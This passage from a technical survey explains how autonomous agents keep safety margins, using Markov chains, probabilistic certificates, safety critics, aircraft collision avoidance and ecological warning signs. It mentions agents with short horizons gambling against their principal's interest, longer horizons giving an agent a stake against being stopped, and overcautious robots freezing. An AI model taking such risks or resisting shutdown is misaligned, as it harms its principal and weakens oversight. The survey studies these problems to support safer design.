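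To find robust plans, the planner tracks the facts that events could have changed by each step. An action may rely only on facts that no event could have made false. This rules out some plans that would work, but it lets an ordinary planner do the search.

In one example, an underwater vehicle must cross a ship's path. The ship needs eight steps to get in the way and the vehicle needs five to cross, so the vehicle goes ahead. At a later crossing the ship could arrive first, so the vehicle stops in a safe cell, checks where the ship is and passes behind it.

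Chrpa and colleagues tested the method on six problems of this kind and six in which an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear. They ran each method 100 times on each problem, and the table shows the range of success rates across the 12 problems.

| When the agent changes its plan | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| After every outside event | 0 to 93 |
| When its next action becomes impossible | 1 to 98 |
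| When the next state would be too close to a dead end | 80 to 100 |
| Only in safe states | 100 |

They also tried a planner that prepares for every possible outcome, which solved only one of the 12 problems within half an hour.

The method needs experts to specify safe states that are close enough together for robust plans to connect them. If three shrinking platforms lie in a row, no fixed sequence of moves is certain to work, because the last platform may disappear under the agent. The agent could wait on the first platform until the others were large, and step back if its own became small. Since this strategy depends on what happens along the way, the method can't find it, so the agent survives by staying on solid ground forever but fails its task.

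### When the agent plans for less time than its principal

Besides making agents overlook danger, a short horizon can make a known danger worth risking. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget runs out and bear no losses beyond it.

In one example, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. If the agent runs out of money, the game ends and the agent owes nothing. The table shows how much money the agent ends with on average if it plays optimally after the first round.

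| Rounds | Gold first | Silver first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.875 | $6.50 |
| 10 | $10 | $11 |

In the short game, the agent risks only its $1 and two further rounds for a chance at $10. In the long game, losing the first flip also costs it nine rounds of income. Choosing silver first is better in any game longer than eight rounds.

Suppose the agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation that gave it the task. If the principal cares about ten rounds but the agent plans only three ahead, the agent flips the gold coin and is bankrupt after the first round in half of all games. This happens without any error in its program, because the agent is maximising what it was told to maximise.

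The principal may also have to pay the agent's debts. In the three-round game, the agent's best strategy would then leave the principal with $1.25 on average, compared with $4 from choosing silver every time.

A larger penalty for bankruptcy doesn't help here, because the agent can't lose more than it has. The penalty in Thomas and colleagues' method works only because the agent keeps receiving it after the failure. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to make a safe alternative more rewarding instead. This works only if some available action can't lead to the bad outcome.

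The principal can also lengthen the agent's horizon. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of continuing divided by how much safer the cautious action is. If the risky action is only slightly more dangerous, the horizon may have to be very long. In another example, an assistant can give an elaborate answer that has a 5% chance of driving the user away. When its budget of goodwill is low, it stops taking this risk only once its horizon reaches a threshold between 100 and 200 steps.

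Even a long horizon shrinks as the task nears its end. An agent that chose silver at the start of a long game may choose gold in the last rounds if its budget is still low. A principal who wants to use the remaining budget afterwards would have to give that budget a value in the agent's objective. A longer horizon also makes continuing worth more to the agent, which could be a problem if people want to stop the agent.

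Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, but silver when told to answer quickly. These results fit the theory, but the researchers present them only as an illustration, without statistics. Some of the reasoning was also wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose silver in the ten-round game after valuing gold's winnings at $4.50 instead of the correct $9.

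### How far the model can be trusted

The coin player knows the odds exactly, so looking further ahead can only help it. With a learned model, errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose the model adds 1 cm of error to a robot's predicted position at each step, and existing errors grow by 10% per step. After 10 steps the error is 16 cm, and after 50 steps it is nearly 12 m. By then the planner may miss real obstacles and avoid imaginary ones. If the errors only added up without growing, the total after 50 steps would be 50 cm, which may be acceptable. How far ahead it is useful to look therefore depends on how quickly the system amplifies errors, as well as on how accurate the model is.

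Thomas and colleagues limit the error by starting each simulation from a real state and stopping after ten steps. Ten steps are enough if H* is below ten. If H* is 500, ten steps can miss the danger, while simulating 500 steps may produce worthless predictions. A learned estimate of what lies beyond the horizon, like the one in dynamic shielding, can help, but it isn't guaranteed to be right in situations the agent has never experienced.

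A terminal safe set makes an imperfect model more useful, because the model's predictions have to be accurate only until the fallback has made the system safe. For the car at 20 m/s, that takes 4 s of braking. But errors during braking still matter. On the wet road from the first section, the car needs 50 m to stop instead of the predicted 40 m, so the check has to leave at least 10 m to spare. If the possible error grows with every step, longer plans need more spare room, and eventually extending the horizon makes the filter more restrictive.

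Looking far ahead is hardest to avoid when the agent has no quick fallback. The spacecraft can't just stop, and a short simulation won't show its air running out months later. But its designers can calculate once how much fuel the return journey takes from each point on the route. The planner can then look a few hours ahead and reject any plan that would leave too little fuel to return.

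## Measuring the margin when outcomes are uncertain

The methods so far divide states into those from which the agent can avoid failure and those from which it can't. This division often stops being useful when outcomes depend on chance. Reachability analysis, for example, handles wind by assuming a limit on its strength, but gusts that follow a bell curve have no limit. A gust large enough to cause failure is then possible in every state, so the worst-case backward reachable tube covers all of them. If the designer picks a cut-off, the calculation treats gusts above it as impossible and those just below it as certain.

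Small risks also add up. An agent with a 1% risk of failure at each step has a 63% risk of failure over 100 steps, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. To keep the risk over 100 steps below 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.01%. The designer therefore needs to know how likely failure is within a given time, especially within the response time.

### A chain that ends in failure

A *Markov chain* moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* illustrates this with R. A. Howard's image of a frog jumping between lily pads. A state is *absorbing* if the system can never leave it. In an *absorbing Markov chain*, the system can reach an absorbing state from every state, and the states that are not absorbing are called *transient*.

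Suppose a system starts in a precursor state. At each step it moves to a warning state with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. From the warning state it moves to a failure state with probability 0.2 per step, and it cannot leave the failure state. A correction takes three steps, so it comes too late if the system fails during those steps.

From the warning state, the system survives three steps with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so a correction comes too late in 48.8% of cases. From the precursor state, failure takes at least two steps. It happens at the second step with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and at the third, if the system spends one extra step in either state, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.034. A correction that starts in the precursor state therefore comes too late in 5.4% of cases.

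| Steps a correction takes | Too late from the precursor state | Too late from the warning state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 36% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 89.3% |

For larger chains, the same calculation uses a matrix Q of the probabilities of moving between transient states in one step. Qʰ gives these probabilities for h steps. Each row of Qʰ adds up to the probability that a system starting in that row's state has not yet been absorbed, so the probability of failure within h steps is 1 minus that sum.

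The *fundamental matrix* N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the average number of steps the system spends in each transient state. In the example it is:

| Starting state | Steps in the precursor state | Steps in the warning state | Expected time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Warning | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The expected time to failure can be misleading. From the warning state, it averages five steps and a correction takes three, but the correction fails almost half the time despite the apparent margin of two steps. If failure always came exactly five steps after the warning, the average would be the same but every correction would succeed. A Markov chain can represent that case too, but it needs five warning states in a row, because the transition probabilities from a single state don't depend on how long the system has been in it.

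Some precursors clear by themselves. Suppose the precursor state also clears with probability 0.3 per step, and "cleared" is a second absorbing state. If R lists the probabilities of moving from transient to absorbing states, NR gives the chance of ending in each absorbing state. From the precursor state, the system now has a 25% chance of failing and a 75% chance of clearing. Correcting at once leaves a 4.8% risk of failure, while waiting for the warning state leaves 25% × 48.8% = 12.2%. But three quarters of the immediate corrections are unnecessary, so the better alarm threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Some monitors for language-model agents use the same mathematics and infer the states from what the agent does.

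### Which risk to limit

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut or a footpath, both ten steps long. The shortcut begins by crossing a busy road, with a 5% risk of failure, and each step after that has a 0.1% risk. Every step of the footpath has a 1% risk. A failure costs $10,000 on the shortcut and $1,000 on the footpath.

| Quantity | Shortcut | Footpath |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk in any one step | 5% | 1% |
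| Risk within the first three steps | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Risk over the whole route | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Expected time to failure if the robot kept going | 951 steps | 100 steps |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of trips | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The shortcut is better for the whole route and has a much longer expected time to failure. The footpath is better on the other three measures. The average over the worst outcomes, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), is the only one of these measures that accounts for how bad a failure is.

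A limit on the risk per step is easy to check but allows more total risk the longer the task lasts. If all failures are permanent and equally bad, the risk over the whole task is the natural measure. An overseer who needs three steps to respond should also look at the risk within three steps, which is higher on the shortcut even though the expected time to failure there is 951 steps.

An average recovery time has a similar weakness. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring the risk from AI systems, uses a standard result to bound the average time a system takes to return to a safe set. Suppose a measure of danger is never negative and falls by at least 3 per step on average while the system is outside the set. If the measure starts at 12, the average return time is at most 12/3 = 4 steps. By itself, this bound guarantees only that the chance of taking 40 steps or longer is at most one in ten.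 The paper also cautions that someone has to show that the particular system has this steady average fall.

The action with the best chance of survival can also differ from the one with the highest expected reward, as with Jarne Ornia and colleagues' assistant from the previous section. The user's goodwill is at 10, one round remains, and the user leaves if goodwill runs out. Asking for more detail always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 90% and otherwise subtracts 20. An elaborate answer adds 10 with probability 95% and otherwise subtracts 100. The agent can't lose more than the 10 it has, so either loss counts as 10.

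| Reply | Average change in goodwill | Chance that the user stays | Average change as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 90% | 8 |
| Elaborate answer | 4.5 | 95% | 9 |

A different reply scores best in each column. The agent picks the elaborate answer, although it has the worst possible outcome and a lower average for the user than the moderate answer.

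### A check at each step that limits long-run risk

Calculating the long-run risk of every possible action in real time can be too slow, while limiting only the risk per step lets the total risk grow. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) combines a long-run probability, which a designer can compute in advance, with a check of only the next moment. It builds on *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021).

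Let F(x) be the probability that the system stays safe for a chosen period T, starting from state x. The designer can calculate F for the nominal policy or for the best available one. Without randomness, F under the best policy is 1 where the agent can stay safe for that long and 0 elsewhere, which gives the earlier yes-or-no boundary. Similar functions give the probability of recovering within T from an unsafe state.

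If the acceptable risk is ε, the agent may take only actions that satisfy

expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

This has the same form as the control barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh, with F minus its target in place of h. When F is below its target, it must rise on average.

If α is constant and the average excess over all possible runs starts above zero, it stays above zero, for the same reason that h does. Wang, Jing and colleagues prove the same result for some curved functions in place of a constant α.

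Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, give a version for discrete steps. With a step length of 1 and a constant *a* between 0 and 1, it requires

average F after the next step ≥ F − a(F − (1 − ε))

Let F be the chance of surviving three steps without a correction in the original two-state chain. F is 94.6% in the precursor state and 51.2% in the warning state. After one uncorrected step from the precursor state, the average F is 0.9 × 94.6% + 0.1 × 51.2% = 90.3%. Suppose the target is 90%. With a = 1, the average may fall as low as 90%, so the agent can continue. With a = 0.5, it may fall only to 92.3%, so the agent has to act while still in the precursor state.

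The example also shows where the guarantee can fail. The theorem assumes the agent can always satisfy the condition. In the warning state with a = 1, the agent would have to raise F from 51.2% to an average of 90% in one step, which is impossible if a correction takes three steps. After a permanent failure, F is zero and no action can raise it. The guarantee also covers only the average over runs, so some runs can be in much greater danger than others.

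Wang, Jing and colleagues tested the long-run condition on a simulated point that moves along a line under random noise and fails if its position drops below 1. They compared it with three conditions that cover only the next moment. These limit the average change in the safety margin, the chance that the margin shrinks too fast, or the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. They applied the riskiest action each condition allowed. The long-run condition kept the probability of staying safe near its 90% target. That probability dropped under the other three, most with the limit on the average change and least with the limit on the worst outcomes.

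They then added a trap below position 1.5, where the controls stop working and the point drifts towards failure, although it is still safe at 1.5 itself. The probability stayed at about 80% with the long-run condition and fell to zero with each of the others. The 80% is below the target, probably because no action can satisfy the condition inside the trap. The test also somewhat favours the long-run condition, because it measures the quantity that this condition controls.

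Calculating F takes the most computation. In these tests, each estimate took 10,000 simulated trajectories for a system with one variable, and rare failures take more samples to estimate than common ones.

Wang, Deng and colleagues extended the method to systems with an unknown parameter, which the agent estimates as it goes. They simulated a car that had to stay in its lane on an icy road when it was unknown how slippery the road was. Two existing controllers kept the car in its lane with a planning horizon of 20 steps but failed with 10. The new controller stayed above its 90% target at every horizon tested, because F accounts for what happens beyond the plan. These figures come from only 30 simulations.

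Language models also translated a user's instructions into settings for the controller. When the user wrongly claimed that the icy road was dry, the car started with an estimated friction of 0.82 to 0.90, but its measurements lowered the estimate to about 0.35. The car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of these runs, depending on the language model. The theorem uses the agent's current belief about the road, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that belief is.

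### Learning the risk from experience

When nobody has a model from which to calculate F, an agent can learn a similar quantity from experience. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, with less weight on later failures. Its value Q is 1 in a failure state, and otherwise

Q(s, a) = γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ is a discount factor. The network trains on recorded steps, adjusting its output to bring the two sides closer together.

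*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses such a critic to switch between two policies. A task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate is above a threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained to lower that estimate, acts instead. Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded failures that the researchers produced on purpose, for example by driving the agent at the nearest obstacle.

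The discount and the threshold determine how early recovery starts. The table shows the value that a perfect critic would assign in the original two-state chain without corrections, and where a threshold of 0.2 would trigger recovery.

| γ | Precursor state | Warning state | Recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | in the precursor state |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.64 | in the precursor state |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.32 | in the warning state |
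| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | never |

Without discounting, the critic gives both states the same value, because failure is eventually certain from both. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 delays recovery until the warning state, and the chance that a three-step correction comes too late rises from 5.4% to 48.8%.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, including mazes and picking up a block without toppling others. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to failures during training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the best of five earlier safe-learning methods. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it scored about three times higher than the next best method. Without the recorded failures, Recovery RL did much worse, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for the block task.

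In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy had taken over too late or chosen poor actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the alarm could alert a human supervisor instead. That would help with poor actions but not with late alarms, since a person usually takes longer to respond than a program.

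Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, show how discounting can make a critic assign a low value even to a certain failure. If failure is sure to come within k steps, their lower bound on the critic's value is γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, and this can be very small. Suppose an agent will fail in exactly ten steps unless it changes course within the next two. With γ = 0.8, a perfect critic gives 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. The value passes a threshold of 0.2 only when seven steps remain, one step too late to change course.

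A learned critic also makes mistakes, especially when failures are rare. If an action fails on average once in 1,000 tries, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tries, and the action then looks safe in the data. Putting the agent in danger more often during training gives the critic more failures to learn from. But if recorded steps are replayed more often because they ended in failure, the critic will overestimate the risk of those actions unless the designer corrects for the selection.

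The recovery policy can make the critic's errors worse because it chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk. If ten actions are equally dangerous and the estimates vary, it picks the one whose risk the critic underestimates most. In the two block-lifting tasks, Recovery RL did much better when it planned its recovery with a learned model of the environment than when it used the critic alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

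Honari and colleagues train two critics to estimate risk, use the higher estimate, and store unsafe steps in a separate memory. They reduce the reward for actions with high estimated risk instead of switching policies, so no one has to choose a threshold. In seven simulated robot tasks, their method had considerably fewer failures than six others and earned similar or higher rewards. The designer still has to decide how much performance to give up for safety.

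### Guarantees from samples

A critic's estimate doesn't show how far off it may be. Testing can bound the error, but rare failures require many tests. An agent that fails in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

Some recent methods make such claims for many states at once. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses samples, rather than the system's equations, to certify a barrier condition for a single step. With a chosen confidence, the condition holds with high probability in all but a small share of states. Even where it holds, the remaining risk can add up over many steps. If each step is guaranteed only at 99.9%, the guarantee for 100 steps is about 90%.

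*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) addresses the harder problem of certifying safety for all future time. It separates the probability that misleading samples led to a wrong certificate from the probability that a system starting in the certified region ever fails even though the certificate is right.

No such certificate can exist for the two-state chain, because any fixed risk per step makes failure certain eventually. For one to exist, the risk has to shrink over time, for instance because the system settles in a region that disturbances can't push it out of. This is possible in the paper's setting, where disturbances are random but bounded. With the unbounded gusts described earlier, every region has some risk of failure, and a designer may have to accept a guarantee over a limited period.

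## When acting early costs more than waiting

An agent that responds to every early sign of danger will often respond to dangers that would never have arrived. Each response takes time, uses fuel or leaves work unfinished, and a short wait may show that no response was needed. Whether waiting is better depends mainly on how well late action works.

### A decision about an early sign

Suppose an early sign of danger is real in 5% of cases. Acting at once costs 1 and always works. An agent that waits pays nothing if the sign was false. If the danger is real, the agent has to act late, which costs 3 and succeeds with probability q, and a failure costs another 100. The average cost of waiting is

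0.05 × (3 + 100(1 − q)) = 0.15 + 5(1 − q)

This is less than 1 if q is above 0.83, so waiting can be the better choice even if late action fails in one real emergency out of six. In general, with p for the share of signs that are real and E, L and F for the costs of early action, late action and failure, waiting is better if

q > 1 − (E/p − L)/F

The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the sign is:

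| Share of signs that are real | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.98 |
| More than a third | never |

A longer response time lowers q. Suppose that once a real danger becomes obvious, the system fails with probability 2% at each step until the correction takes effect. A correction that takes r steps then succeeds with probability 0.98ʳ.

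| Steps a correction takes | q | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 2.42 |

Given the same early sign and the same danger, a program that responds in one step should wait, while a person who needs 30 steps should act at the sign. How quickly the danger develops also matters. In the two-state chain from the previous section, the warning state leads to failure with probability 20% per step, so even a one-step correction from there works only 80% of the time, which is too low to justify waiting.

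Waiting also provides information. If an instant test could show whether the sign was real, the agent would act early only in the 5% of cases that need it, at an average cost of 0.05. The test would therefore be worth 0.95 to an agent that would otherwise act at once. Waiting gives the same answer at no direct cost, but it uses up some of the reaction margin.

### A system that waits by design

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen if they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the version on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. At the last second, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

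A member of the development team told Aviation Today (2018) that the system takes over only when the pilot could no longer react in time. It can wait that long because it responds much faster than a person. Waiting keeps it from interfering with a pilot who could still have recovered alone.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) examines how to bring Auto GCAS to light aircraft and lists three principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To avoid interfering, the system has to wait as long as it can while still preventing enough collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's introduction to Auto GCAS explains that non-interference can take priority over the greatest possible safety because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting normal flying, and so lose its protection. In *Trust-Based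 Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS also depended partly on whether it avoided needless interventions.

Acting this late requires a strong corrective action. If the pull-up follows a circular arc, an aircraft diving with level wings at 20° and 200 m/s loses about 61 m of height while pulling up at 5 g and 246 m at 2 g. LeClair and colleagues report that certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. The aircraft descends 68 m every second during the dive, so the 2 g pull-up has to start 2.7 s earlier.

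Suplisson therefore considers the F-16 manoeuvre unsuitable for transport aircraft, tankers and bombers. Her method for these aircraft calculates a route that can also go around the terrain. It could intervene later or needed less forceful control than a system that chooses among five fixed manoeuvres. LeClair and colleagues also found in early flight tests that light aircraft may need less force than expected if the system can choose from several escape routes.

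Air Force flight testers classify dives by how long the pilot has to react before a crash becomes unavoidable. They treat more than 8 s as routine, less than 4 s as medium risk and less than 2.5 s as high risk. Below 1.5 s, they require a proven automatic recovery system. These limits are for alert test crews, and nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities behind them. For an unaware, disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for an automatic system to step in with 4 to 10 s left.

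They propose a goal of at most one needless activation per 1,000 flight hours when an aircraft is cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground. For continuous low flight over mountains, they would allow up to one per ten hours. Their experimental system flew for only 61.3 hours, and even a perfect record over those hours would be consistent with one needless activation every 20 hours. They expect that it will take many simulations to show how rarely such a system fails.

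Needless activations can also be dangerous. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX to warn that a safety system can cause collisions in otherwise safe flight, so showing that it prevents them is not enough. In the example above, if each early action had a 0.5% chance of causing a failure, its average cost would rise from 1 to 1.5. Waiting would then be better for any q above 0.73.

Kamlet (2018) reports in *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* that by July 2018, more than five F-16 pilots had credited the system with saving their lives. LeClair and colleagues report that it significantly reduced crashes into the ground on military fighters, where systems that relied on the pilot to respond had not reduced them as much as desired.

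### A system that weighs alerts against collisions

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend but does not steer. Its designers assume that pilots take 5 s to respond, so it has to act much earlier than Auto GCAS, giving its instructions 15 to 35 s before the two aircraft are closest.

TCAS projects each aircraft's current path in a straight line and issues an instruction if two aircraft would soon pass too close to each other. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of the alerts recorded in the United States involved aircraft that were deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically.

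TCAS can also fail when pilots don't respond as its designers assumed. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. One pilot had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, and TCAS did not reverse its instruction to the other aircraft.

Its planned successor, ACAS X, assigns a large penalty to a near-collision, a small one to an alert, and an extra one to changing an alert later. A computer works backwards one step at a time from the moment of a possible collision. For each state, it calculates the average penalty for every instruction and for staying silent, allowing for random movements of both aircraft. Staying silent leaves open the option of alerting later, so the calculation compares acting now with waiting. It takes about ten minutes and produces a table, which the aircraft checks once a second.

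Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate the result with a simplified model in which pilots always take exactly 5 s to respond. With less than 5 s left, the best choice is silence, because an alert can no longer help. Silence can also be best when there is more time and the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, because it isn't yet clear which will end up above the other. An early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way, but TCAS does not wait in this situation.

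In the precursor of ACAS X described in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011), a near-collision costs 1 and a first alert costs 0.01. If we ignore later changes, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. In one simulated encounter, the average cost was 0.044 for an instruction to descend, 0.046 for no instruction and 0.055 for an instruction to climb, so the system told the pilot to descend. TCAS gave the same instruction six seconds later, too late to prevent a near-collision.

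They also varied the designer's assumption about how pilots respond to a first alert. One version of the precursor assumed that pilots always respond after 5 s. Another assumed that they respond with probability 1/6 each second, so the average is still 5 s but about 13% of pilots take longer than 10 s. The table shows results from half a million simulated encounters, with near-collisions given per million encounters.

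| System | Encounters with an alert | Near-collisions, fixed delay | Near-collisions, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 47.5% | 113 | 269 |
| Precursor, designed for a fixed delay | 11.5% | 58 | 140 |
| Precursor, designed for a varying delay | 12.9% | 59 | 72 |

Both versions of the precursor alerted far less often than TCAS, yet had fewer near-collisions. The version designed for a fixed delay did badly when delays varied, even though the average delay was the same. Designing for variation roughly halved the near-collisions in that case but increased alerts by about 12%. These simulations assumed perfect sensors and an intruder without a collision avoidance system.

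Later simulations of ACAS X gave similar results. Near-collisions fell to 4.8% of the number without any system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues also report 40% fewer alerts overall than with TCAS. Where aircraft were deliberately flying 500 feet apart, alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598. On approaches to parallel runways, they rose from 7,580 to 10,363, because the model behind the table did not include such approaches. All these results come from simulations, not from aircraft in service.

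### When the remedy is slow

Restoring an ecosystem can take years, whereas a pilot can respond to an alert in seconds. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) describes abrupt changes, such as the collapse of a fishery, that people may be unable to reverse in any useful time. The warning sign ecologists usually look for in their measurements is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) found that such indicators can rise too late for slow corrective measures to work.

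Suppose pollution in a lake rises by 1 unit a year, its ecosystem collapses at 100 units, and a warning indicator becomes noticeable at 95. If managers can stop the pollution at once, they can wait for the indicator. If they can only reduce the yearly rise by 0.05 units each year, stopping it takes 20 years. Pollution increases by another 1²/(2 × 0.05) = 10 units in that time, by the formula for a car's stopping distance. The managers therefore have to start by 90 units, five years before the indicator would become noticeable at the original rate.

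The indicators can also be unreliable. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) reports limited success with real lakes, and some kinds of abrupt change are not expected to show critical slowing down. Frequent false signs favour waiting, but a slow remedy can be a stronger reason to act early. If late action never works (q = 0), waiting leads to an average loss of 5.15 with the figures from the first example. Acting at once is then better as long as more than about 1% of signs are real.

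### Too much caution

Caution can stop an agent from doing its job. Oh and colleagues point out that early methods for robots near people guarded against the worst thing a person might do, which can make the robots too cautious. For example, a person in the middle of a 4 m wide corridor who walks at 1.5 m/s can reach either wall in 1.3 s. A robot that needs 3 s to pass and has to allow for every possible movement finds no safe path, so it stops. Stopping can itself be dangerous, such as in the middle of a road.

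A limit on total risk can have the same effect. Suppose a route passes 20 people and each has a 1% chance of stepping into the robot's way. The chance that at least one does is 18%, so a planner that counts each such step as a collision would reject the route under any lower limit. But the robot will see each person as it approaches and can usually stop in time, so the real risk is much lower. The planner is too cautious because it ignores what the robot will learn along the way.

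Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. LeClair and colleagues write that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that give many needless alerts. Oh and colleagues write that lane-keeping systems in ordinary cars reduce lane departures but can make a car bounce between the lane markings, and that some drivers lose confidence in them and turn them off.

The waiting calculation assumed that somebody always acts on the early sign. Suppose the overseer has learned to ignore half of the early alarms, and every real danger ignored this way leads to failure. The average cost of early alarms then rises from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. A late alarm that the overseer always obeys would be better for any q above 0.43, even though late action might fail more than half the time. Designers of guards for language-model agents face the same problem when people have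 to review each alarm.

### Cheaper ways to act early

An agent can also take a small precaution at the first sign of danger and leave the more disruptive action for later. TCAS does this by announcing "Traffic, Traffic" before it gives any instruction, which helps the pilot find the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre.

If notifying the overseer at the early sign costs 0.1 and shortens a later correction from 30 steps to 5, the average cost with the numbers in the second table is 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73, compared with 1 for acting at once and 2.42 for waiting without notice. Notifying the overseer prevents no failures by itself, but it makes late action much more likely to work.

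Even a notification can be a nuisance. LeClair and colleagues recommend a visual warning just before Auto GCAS takes over, but advise against a sound then. For racing drivers, Oh and colleagues suggest cues that coach the driver before their safety filter has to change the controls. They leave open which cues would work best, and warn that visual ones may change how people drive in unintended ways.

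The gradual filters described earlier also make early action less disruptive, because their first corrections are small. A weaker instruction can do the same. In one of Kochenderfer and colleagues' simulated encounters, TCAS issued an instruction to descend across the other aircraft's path, then reversed it to a climb. ACAS X only issued an instruction not to descend, and the crew probably did not intend to descend anyway.

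A better model can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, as the precursor of ACAS X did in simulation. But the improvement is limited to situations that the model represents, as the case of the parallel runways shows.

### Choosing between the two policies

Acting late makes sense when most early signs of danger are false, acting early is expensive or risky, and the late remedy is fast, strong and well tested. Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground, meets all three conditions. The same pull-up would come too late on a heavy aircraft that can't pull up as hard, or if a pilot had to carry it out after hearing an alarm.

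Keeping a margin is better if an early response costs little and the remedy is slow or its timing is unpredictable. The benefit of a margin also grows with the severity of failure. If a failure in the first example cost 10,000 instead of 100, waiting would be better only for q above 0.9983. To show that level of reliability with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 1,760 late corrections in a row without a failure. Simulations can provide that many trials if the model is accurate, but few designers could run that many on the real system.

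## Keeping a way back when the dangers cannot be listed

The tools described so far start from a failure set. For an aircraft, an engineer can define most of that set as collisions. Nobody can write one for an agent that does tasks as different as tidying a laboratory and reorganising a company's files, because it could ruin too many things to list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent carrying a box across a room. If its reward covers only the box, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

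When designers cannot list every danger, the proposed alternative is for the agent to avoid actions that nobody could undo, or to keep many later choices open, so that people can still correct whatever the designers forgot. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes design as a repeated game in which the designers set a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct the reward after seeing what went wrong. Correcting the reward is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment the correction was meant to protect.

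### Why an irreversible choice costs extra

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made the underlying argument in studies of irreversible choices. They argued that if information will arrive later, a planner who compares only average gains and losses will make such choices too readily.

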